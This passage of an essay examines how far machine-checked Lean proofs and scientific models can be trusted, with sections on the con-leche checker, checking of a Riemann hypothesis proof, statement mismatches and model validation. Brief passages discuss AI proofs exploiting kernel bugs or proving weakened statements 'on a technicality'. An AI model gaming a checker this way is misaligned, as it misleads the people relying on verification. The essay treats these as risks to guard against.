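Breitner thought the real solution was a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, but had not finished. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to try a checker that would instead justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It worked on a large part of Mathlib, but the added justifications made it too slow, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

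The project that followed was con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote both the checker and a proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura explains, "consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model assigns a set to every expression. If [e] is the set for an expression e, and con-leche accepts that e has type t, then

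[e] ∈ [t].

Lean treats a statement as a type whose members are its proofs. The statement False has no proofs, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof e of False, then [e] would belong to the empty set, which is impossible. One proof about the checker therefore rules out any successful "disproof" like Kumar's, whatever programming tricks it uses, as long as the proof's assumptions are true and the computer runs the checker correctly.

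The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The model comes from Carneiro's earlier work, which uses ordinary set theory plus some very large infinite sets. If that theory were contradictory, con-leche's proof would give no protection, but set theorists have studied such sets for many decades without finding a contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of mathematics of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean alone therefore cannot show that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction.

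The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so checking a proof with both programs guards against errors in either compiler. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, except that people compare the checkers' verdicts instead of their machine code.

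Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and it executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October 2026, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. A single command runs all four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

### Checking the new checker with the old kernel

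Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. People wanted a verified checker because they had found bugs in that kernel, so this looks circular.

If con-leche were the only program to check the proof of its own correctness, the reasoning would be circular. A checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too, so its approval would be worthless. The official kernel, which is a different program, also checks the proof, and it only has to be right about this one. Most of the reported kernel bugs would not have affected an ordinary proof, because triggering them required a program that sent specially constructed definitions to the kernel.

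The kernel's past bugs still leave some doubt about con-leche. But someone who checks a thousand untrusted proofs with the official kernel gives a thousand authors a chance to exploit a bug in it. If she uses con-leche, none of them can exploit such a bug. She depends instead on the kernel having been right about one proof, which existed before theirs and which other people can examine with as many checkers as they like.

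Claude wrote the proof, and it might have exploited a kernel bug instead of finding a real argument. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring, but checking con-leche's proof with a kernel that does not share the official one's code is a stronger safeguard.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers were used on 20 November 2026 on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results of one set of checks from that day. Every file compiled without errors. The main theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the author had not simply assumed the hypothesis under another name.

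| Checker | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| Nanoda | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, using 80 threads |
| Lean4lean | Accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a time limit for five of them |
| Con-leche, newest version | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes, using 64 threads |
| Con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean | Gave no verdict |

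The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Consistency doesn't require a checker to accept every valid proof, just as CompCert's theorem allows the compiler to refuse to compile a program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-ron had accepted the proof too by the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same stored proof file. The checkers worked from this file, so no malicious code in the original could interfere with them.

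Sutherland had compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits had found. But nanoda, a Rust program, doesn't use that part of Lean, and the instructions for con-leche call for a later version, in which the developers had fixed the fault.

The speed of all this is good evidence for Pollack's side of the argument with DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. Alpöge's proof became more credible over a day as more people repeated the checks with more programs, though few of them can have understood the proof. Even the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, so not everyone can run one on their own computer, but a doubter can rent a large enough machine for an afternoon.

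### Where the regress stops

Besides relying on a proof accepted by another trusted checker, people can read a checker's code, look for inputs that break it, and compare its results with those of other programs. These methods are not conclusive, but they do not require a verified checker. The regress of checkers is therefore not vicious, because nobody has to complete it before anything in it can support anything else.

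Pollack thought that verifying a whole computer system could not solve the problem by itself, since someone would need a trusted checker for that verification too. He did suggest a way out, which was to use a machine simple enough for a person to understand completely to check the verification of a more practical one. Nobody seems to have done this for Lean. Its users rely on several partial checks with different weaknesses:

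| Possible fault | Does con-ron guard against it? | Does nanoda guard against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in con-leche's consistency proof | No, because con-ron relies on the same proof | Yes, unless it has a matching bug |
| A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime | Yes | Yes |
| A fault in the program that writes out the stored proof | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| A design fault in the processor | Only on a different kind of processor | Only on a different kind of processor |
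| A contradiction in the set theory | No | No |

Neither checker fully covers the last three rows. Many people use these parts of the trusted base, and a common processor has done so many calculations that someone would probably have noticed any frequent error. But if all the checkers depend on the same faulty part, comparing them will not reveal the fault.

A checker's long use is weaker evidence that it can catch deliberate attacks than that it can catch accidental errors. Anyone checking a proof from an unknown source therefore has good reason to use up-to-date checkers and run them on an exported file, away from the author's code. If the author is honest, the remaining doubt is mostly about accidental errors, and several separately written checkers are very unlikely to miss the same one.

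## Whether the thing proved is the thing meant

Even when five checkers correctly accept a proof, it may be a proof of the wrong theorem. According to the reference manual for Lean, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Someone has to compare the formal statement with what its writers meant.

### Why no proof can close the gap

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that the items of its output B be in increasing order:

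B₁ ≤ B₂ ≤ … ≤ Bₖ.

A routine could meet this specification by always returning an empty list, as with the weakened contract for Sort. She could add that every item in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa, but the routine could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Requiring each item to occur equally often in both lists rules that out. But if she uses the routine for names, it may still put "Zoe" before "adam", because computers commonly rank capital letters before small ones. She found each fault by comparing a formula with what she wanted.

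To prove that the final specification S matches her wishes, she would first have to write those wishes as another formula, W. A proof assistant could check a proof that S implies W, but she would then have to ask whether W matches her wishes, and adding a third formula would only repeat the problem. At some point she has to compare a formula with her intention, which isn't a formula, so no proof covers that comparison. The best she can do is choose a W so short and familiar that she is unlikely to misread it.

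Even a short statement can contain a mistake. On Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits on one line of Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement is a legitimate statement. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement.

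Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous than those that make it harder. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, which concerns pairs of prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number satisfied the attempt's faulty definition of "prime". A statement that begins "for all primes p and q" is true if there are no primes, so Isabelle correctly accepted the proof.

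Problems that ask for an answer have a similar weakness. If the task is to find a formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, people expect n(n + 1)/2, but "1 + 2 + … + n" also equals the sum. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a tool for checking Lean proofs, warns that it doesn't check the form of an answer, because "closed-form solution" is ambiguous.

### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

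In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such a claim, particularly if AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them all. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal one?
2. Can Lean compile the code?
3. Is that statement what the code really proves?
4. Does the proof take advantage of a bug in Lean's official kernel?

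Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but compiling may take a large machine. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

A Lean proof can compile without proving what it seems to prove. In February 2026, Terence Tao warned that an AI-generated proof might use axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes a user who redefines the natural numbers or basic operations and then proves something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

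Buzzard's findings on OpenAI's October papers show why the first question needs separate attention. Around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, or about one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof in full generality of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

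OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. He has no reason to think the other results would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet done all the tests.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all the files, after two were repaired because the newest version of Lean could no longer compile them. But when AI agents compared the site's prose with the files, they found thirteen statements that went beyond what the files proved, and the site corrected them. The agents listed another twenty to address later. In most of those, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed what the definition was meant to represent. This was a small site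 reviewing its own work, but it shows how a file can pass every mechanical test while its description is wrong.

### How long a statement can be

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, because Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. The Hodge conjecture is about which features of certain geometric shapes come from smaller shapes inside them that are defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures, a collection run by Google DeepMind, relied on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

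Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, could read those 10,000 lines in about three and a half days, compared with more than twelve years for the whole Fermat proof. A mistake in any one of the 10,000 lines could still change the meaning of the conjecture. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal proofs to oversee AI, argues that a person no longer has to keep every line of a proof in mind, only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

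A participant on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's forum, pointed out that a referee has no more need to check definitions used only inside a proof than to check every lemma. With SafeVerify, a tool that Jason Rute recommended on the same forum (2025), the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs go in one file and the full proof goes in another, so a reader knows which file to judge.

A shared library also spreads the work of checking what formal statements mean. The Lean community warns that a statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" isn't necessarily the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib contains checked statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, so readers of a new proof of either can check whether it proves Mathlib's version.

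### The prize problem and the problem people meant

A formal statement can match its source exactly and still not capture the intended question, if the source doesn't capture it either. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that checking it in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

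Charles Fefferman's official wording of the Navier-Stokes problem, written in 2000, includes an option that allows an external force, such as gravity, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a force specially constructed to cause the blow-up. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and that three mathematicians soon proved OpenAI's method cannot work in that case. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled but "the most important problem" unsolved.

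Comparing the Lean code with the official wording would not have revealed this, because the proof does answer the question as Fefferman wrote it. Experts also disagree about which question was the right one, so no statement could match what all of them intended. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that OpenAI's proof completed, thinks it makes complete sense to include a force, because every known fluid is subject to one.

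### The written proof beside the code

OpenAI also published its proof as a paper in ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful check in Lean does not guarantee that such a written proof is correct. People often judge an AI model's translation of a proof into Lean by whether Lean accepts it, but Lean will accept any valid proof of the theorem, including one that differs from the original.

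They demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but this factorization gives −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the one they had supplied is still wrong.

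In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean code uses m + 5. The paper's argument breaks F into waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves

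|k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ × |k| × |k|ᵐ = |k|⁻³.

The frequencies lie on a two-dimensional grid, so the number at a distance of about r from the centre is proportional to r. With terms of size r⁻³, the total is roughly the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite. The Lean proof uses terms of size |k|⁻⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. The paper's count is correct if its estimate of how many derivatives are lost in solving the equation is correct, but Lean checked only the weaker result.

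The second mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound uses one measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof is different.

These mismatches cast no doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Their examples show only that the Lean check doesn't certify the paper's lemmas as printed. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 bound should check the paper's argument herself, or instead use the m + 5 bound that Lean has checked.

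DeDeo and Duede had already separated the two issues in March. They say a formal proof corresponds to a written one only if it represents the theorem adequately and tracks the steps of the argument. Adequate representation is enough for someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true, but checking whether a particular argument works also requires tracking. Tracking is harder to judge because Lean's automated tools can complete steps in ways that people find mysterious. Formal proofs do offer many places to compare with the written proof. The written proof of one recent theorem, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, has 17 labelled statements, and its Lean version has at least 910 declarations.

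Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Bastounis and his colleagues, but a remark about verified software in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) would answer some of their concern. Langley writes that once the statement is correct, at least in theory, the proof's contents don't matter and "only its existence matters". An engineer who relies on the seL4 kernel can accept this because she doesn't need a readable version of the proof. But mathematicians often read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a wrong written proof beside a correct formal one could mislead them badly.

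Bastounis and his colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. If the equation has such a solution for every number, n doesn't exist, and a faithful translator should reject the definition as it stands. They prove that no program can correctly decide whether n exists for every polynomial, even with the help of an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. The result doesn't rule out checking a particular definition, and a translator could often avoid the question by adding the assumption that n exists.

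### What counts as evidence

People can still have good evidence that a formal statement means what they intended. Reading the definitions often reveals a missing condition, but readers can overlook a library's conventions. In an example from Bastounis and his colleagues, a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 without warning, and Lean accepts a theorem about n even though the textbook's definition gives it no value.

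The value of reading also depends on the reader. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined one book in which 56 percent of the target statements were supposedly successful, and could not find one without a fatal error.

Testing a definition on known cases is a good way to catch crude mistakes. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would have exposed the faulty definition in Isabelle. But a test covers only the cases someone thinks of. The programmer who tries her sorting specification only on lists without repeated items won't notice that it lets the routine drop duplicates. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of the project to formalize sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that some bugs stay hidden until someone tries something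 "very bizarre or very deep".

One can also check a definition by proving consequences that a correct one should have. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a group theorist could prove that the group defined in Tau Ceti has that many. This would rule out many errors, but a wrong definition can have some of the right consequences. For example, two different finite simple groups both have 20,160 elements, so counting elements would not tell them apart.

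Independent restatement means having a second person write the statement without seeing the first version, then trying to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If one person forgot to exclude zero from Fermat's Last Theorem and the other remembered, the attempt would fail and reveal the difference. The method would not help if both people misunderstood the theorem in the same way, and two versions from the same AI model are especially likely to share a mistake. It also would not have resolved the argument over the Navier–Stokes problem, because two faithful translations of Fefferman's wording would both have allowed a force.

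A proof is also evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard thinks it is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the classification is right. If a mistake had replaced the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, adding a group that doesn't belong would leave it true.

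How much a proof supports a statement depends on how hard the intended theorem is. Suppose a formal statement has a 90 percent chance of being right, an 8 percent chance of being false because of a mistake, and a 2 percent chance of being trivially true because of one. An AI model will always prove the trivial version and never the false one. If it would prove the intended theorem half the time, then once it finds a proof, the probability that the statement is right is

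(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 96 percent.

If the intended theorem is so hard that the model would prove it only once in 100 attempts, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 31 percent.

A proof of a theorem that people already know how to prove makes the formal statement more credible, while a surprising proof of a famous open problem is a reason to reread the definitions. Tao warned that a subtle error in a statement can let someone prove it "on a technicality", particularly if AI wrote both the statement and the proof. A very long proof is somewhat reassuring, because a model that could use any valid proof would probably have taken a shortcut if there had been one.

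## When a close fit between model and problem justifies trust

To trust a machine-checked theorem, someone has to compare its formal statement with what people meant by it. Programs that track missiles or predict floods also have to match the physical world, which a specification can get wrong even when it expresses exactly what its writers intended.

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe the signal, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought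 of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of the specification, and a program that met that specification would still have mistaken the moon for missiles.

### Correct with respect to what

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, points out that people form a model of a problem before they write a program to solve it. A model keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by the iron in them. A bicycle contains too little, so a cyclist may wait a long time for a green light. Smith once saw the lights change while a tractor was only halfway across a junction, because the system was designed for faster vehicles.

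Programmers write both the program and its specification in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows only that the program and specification agree, not that the model matches the world, which is why Smith wanted to call it a proof of "relative consistency". Simulations have the same limitation. If the people who simulate an attack on a warning system forget the moon, the simulation won't include it. This worried Smith because the United States was planning a missile-defence system, with an estimated ten million lines of code, that nobody could test under real conditions without a nuclear war.

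Later writers on software safety have made similar points. Michael Jackson calls the formal description of a non-formal world "inevitably imperfect", though he thinks verification tools can help. Nancy Leveson, who had tested whether separately written programs fail independently, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", as quoted in a post by egdaylight.

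Peter Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion about verification drastic. Smith is right about what a proof covers, but he also writes that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. People can find out whether a particular model is good enough without such a general theory, just as they can find out whether a map leads to the station without a theory of all maps. Checking the model can still be the hardest part of the work. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, think that people can verify programs with a high degree of confidence, and that validating the mathematical models is the main bottleneck.

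### What fit is

A model *fits* its target for a given question if the answer calculated from the model matches, within a stated error, the answer you would get from the target itself. Suppose a shepherd has 30 sheep in one field and 45 in another. She can drive them together and count them, or she can add 30 and 45 on paper. Both methods give 75, so addition fits this question exactly.

Addition does not fit every question about combining things. Mixing 50 millilitres of water with 50 millilitres of pure alcohol gives about 96 millilitres, because the molecules pack together more closely. The sum 50 + 50 = 100 is still correct, so checking the calculator would not reveal a problem. Addition does fit if we add the weights instead of the volumes.

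In symbols, let s be a situation in the world and f(s) the answer that the world would give. Someone describes s in the model's terms as m(s), a calculation c turns this description into a result, and someone reads the result as an answer r about the world. The model fits over a range of situations D, with error ε, if

|r(c(m(s))) − f(s)| ≤ ε for every s in D.

A program may not carry out the model's calculation exactly. If its output is within δ of the model's answer, and the model's answer is within ε of the truth, then the output is within δ + ε of the truth. For the program that predicts the tide in a harbour, δ might be 1 centimetre and ε 30 centimetres in calm weather. A ship with 50 centimetres to spare could then rely on the output, but not in a strong wind that raised ε to 60 centimetres.

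### The pendulum

The motion of a pendulum shows how people can know the error of a model in advance. Let L be the length of the pendulum, g the strength of gravity and θ its angle from the vertical, in radians. If nothing slows the pendulum down, its angle changes according to

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where θ″ is the rate at which its turning speed changes. This equation has no simple formula for the period, the time taken by one full swing there and back. But sin θ is close to θ when the angle is small. Replacing sin θ with θ gives the formula taught in schools,

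T₀ = 2π√(L/g).

For a pendulum one metre long, the formula gives 2.006 seconds however wide the swing. A real pendulum takes longer. The simplified equation uses θ where the pull of gravity depends on sin θ, so it brings the pendulum back too strongly. At 10 degrees θ is only 0.5 percent larger than sin θ, but at 60 degrees it is 21 percent larger. If θ₀ is the widest angle the pendulum reaches, the true period is

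T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

| Widest angle | True period of a one-metre pendulum | How far the formula understates it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.010 seconds | 0.2% |
| 20° | 2.021 seconds | 0.8% |
| 60° | 2.153 seconds | 7% |
| 90° | 2.368 seconds | 15% |

Whether 0.2 percent is a small error depends on the use. A pupil who times ten swings with a stopwatch will not notice a difference of 0.04 seconds. But if a clockmaker used the formula to choose the length of a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the clock would lose almost three minutes a day.

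### Five conditions

The pendulum suggests five conditions under which a close fit gives someone good grounds for relying on an output:

1. The model represents the features of the target that matter to the question.
2. Its operations preserve the relations between those features that matter.
3. Someone has good evidence for a limit on the error.
4. The inputs stay in the range where that limit holds.
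5. If the model stopped fitting, someone would notice.

The formula for the pendulum includes length and gravity and leaves out the colour of the weight, which makes no difference. It also leaves out air resistance, which would matter if the weight were a table-tennis ball. It preserves the relation between length and time, since a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing in both the formula and reality. The series for T gives the error at each angle, and anyone can see how wide the swing is. Someone who wrongly used the formula at 60 degrees would find out by timing 100 swings, which would take 215 seconds instead of the predicted 201.

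If the limit on the error is right and the inputs stay in range, the answer is accurate enough, and no other condition is logically necessary. But nobody can test every input. People are usually justified in extending the limit to untested cases because they know that the model represents the right features and preserves the right relations. Being able to notice a failure protects them if they were wrong about any of this.

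The model at Thule left out the moon, so each moonrise could produce inputs it was not built for. People recognized the false alarm because they had time to consider that Khrushchev was in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely. Smith mainly feared systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, too quickly for anyone to make that kind of check.

### Problems that are already formal

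Some problems are defined by rules, so a model can match them exactly. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. In some of these positions, one side can force checkmate only after more than 500 moves, and strong players cannot explain what most of the moves are for. They can still trust the result, because the program uses the same rules as the players.

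Even here, the program has to use the right rules. In chess tournaments, a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that ignores this rule can report a forced win that is correct under its own rules, even though the opponent could claim a draw in a tournament.

Smith thinks mathematics has so little trouble with the relation between model and world because its subject matter largely consists of models and abstract structures. The relation is less simple in tax law, where a program can apply a tax rate perfectly but someone has to decide which rate applies. In Britain, value-added tax is due on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes, and in 1991 a tribunal ruled that a Jaffa Cake, a small disc of sponge topped with orange jelly and chocolate, was a cake. The doubt in such cases is about how to describe the situation in the model's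 terms, m(s), not about the calculation.

### Models from well-confirmed theory

A few laws describe the motion of planets extremely well, even though people did not write the rules that planets follow. Space is nearly empty and the sun's gravity dominates, so a model can leave out almost everything else. Astronomers can predict the time of a solar eclipse years ahead to within seconds, and people who know no physics can safely plan a trip around the prediction.

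Astronomers also know how inaccurate the theory can be. In the nineteenth century, their careful measurements showed that the long axis of Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws implied. The difference is 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained it. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they remain accurate enough for most purposes.

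A good theory can also show where its predictions stop being reliable. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that small errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years, so an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would make it impossible to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit in 100 million years. The same equations reliably predict next year's eclipses but are useless for predicting eclipses that far ahead.

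### Open systems

Few natural systems are as simple as the planets. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Its examples are mostly models of groundwater, some of which governments use to judge whether a site is safe for nuclear waste.

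Part of their argument is that natural systems are open, meaning that things the model leaves out can always affect the result. A groundwater model requires values for how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Hydrologists would have to dig up the whole site to know these values perfectly. They can measure them in only a limited number of places, usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks of rock in the model.

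A true model would match the observations, but a match doesn't show that the model is true. Different models can produce the same results, and two mistakes in one model can cancel each other without anyone knowing. The same logic applies if a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. Finding her at home working doesn't show that it is raining, since she may have decided to work even though it is sunny.

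Taken alone, this point about logic would also count against well-supported theories, since no number of correctly predicted eclipses could prove a theory of gravity true. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and more strongly when they are numerous and varied. They also set a demanding standard for validation, which requires showing that a model represents the real processes in a system. Their argument allows for the more modest aim of showing that a model is accurate enough for a stated use.

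Their evidence from real models is more damaging. Hydrologists commonly *calibrate* a groundwater model by adjusting its uncertain inputs until its results match past measurements. Some then compare the model with measurements they had set aside, and call it verified if these match too. But the comparison usually fails at first, so they adjust the model again, and the data they had set aside become part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". In a review of five cases where people later checked a calibrated model's predictions, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some misrepresented the underground system, and others failed because conditions changed in ways nobody had expected.

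Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, object to the word "validated" because it suggests to the public that a model is correct, which many modellers would not claim. A statement such as "the model predicts water levels to within half a metre for wells in this valley at current pumping rates" is less likely to mislead.

### Adequate for what purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks even talk of confirming a model can mislead people. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the whole model is true. If people think a good match confirms the whole model, they may also trust results that the match does not support. She proposes asking instead whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*. In her main definition, a model is adequate if people who use it in a certain kind of situation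 are very likely to achieve that purpose.

One of her examples is a program for predicting storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its purpose might be to tell forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center whether the water will pass a dangerous level at particular places in the next 48 hours. Whether it is adequate depends on the forecasters, their methods and their circumstances as well as on the sea. Even a very accurate model of the sea would be no use to them if it took three days to run or magnified the usual errors in their wind measurements.

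A model can be adequate for one question but not another. Parker discusses a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands until the end of this century. The team could not wait until 2100 to test it, so they checked, among other things, whether it correctly showed when water levels in certain lakes had passed the point where serious damage begins. They also asked experts whether its response to changes in the dikes was plausible. This is weaker evidence, because the experts could be wrong in the same way as the model.

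But the team only needed to rank policies. Suppose one policy would lead to 100 million euros of damage and another to 140 million, and the model overstates all damage by 30 percent. It will estimate 130 million and 182 million, which are both wrong but still rank the policies correctly. The ranking could be wrong if the model overstated the damage much more for the first policy than for the second.

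Joel Katzav objects that Parker's standard is too demanding for climate models, because scientists often cannot tell whether a model will predict long-term changes to within a given margin. He would ask only whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. This is a fair reply, but anyone who uses the results has to remember that the purpose has changed. City planners who learn that their rivers could rise by two metres have a reason to consider higher walls, but they have not learned how likely such a rise is.

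### Climate models and errors that resist tracing

Climate models combine well-confirmed physics with approximations that scientists have to adjust. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025), these models have more than a million lines of code, and no single scientist fully understands one. A typical model divides the atmosphere into blocks, often about 100 kilometres wide. Many clouds are far smaller than that, so the model cannot represent them individually. Instead, it estimates the cloud in each block from quantities such as the average humidity, using formulas called *parameterizations*. Physics doesn't determine every number in these formulas, so scientists tune some of them until the model as a whole behaves realistically.

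Tuning can hide errors. Suppose a model's clouds reflect 2 watts per square metre too little sunlight and its sea ice reflects 2 watts too much. The total is right, so the model matches satellite measurements of reflected sunlight. If a scientist then corrects the clouds, the total becomes wrong by 2 watts, and she could easily conclude that the new clouds are at fault.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that complex models such as these can be tested only as wholes, a view they call confirmation holism. This makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to work out where a model's successes and failures come from. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) explains that they attribute this difficulty to "fuzzy modularity", meaning that the parts of a climate model interact in such complex ways that scientists struggle to assign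 an error to any one of them. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that tuning and quick fixes wear away the boundaries between parts, and that modellers cannot entirely avoid either. In a program with contracts, a wrong result means that some part has broken its guarantee or that some assumption was false, but a cloud formula that scientists have tuned to suit the rest of the model has no separate guarantee to check.

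O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do diagnose some errors. He suggests that they state in advance which errors they expect and build up an "error repertoire", a reference list to guide later work.

Around 2019, several new climate models gave surprisingly high values for *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Some exceeded 5°C, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers 2.5 to 4°C likely. One of these models, the American CESM2, matched the recent climate well. But when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, the simulated world was about 11°C colder than in the nineteenth century, while geological evidence suggests a difference of about 6°C. They traced much of the excess cooling to the way the model handled ice crystals in clouds, but they found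 this fault only after testing the model on a climate very different from the one for which scientists had tuned it.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (Parker 2022) describes how climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities. This is reasonable if the error mainly affects the warming estimates.

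### Matching the past for the wrong reasons

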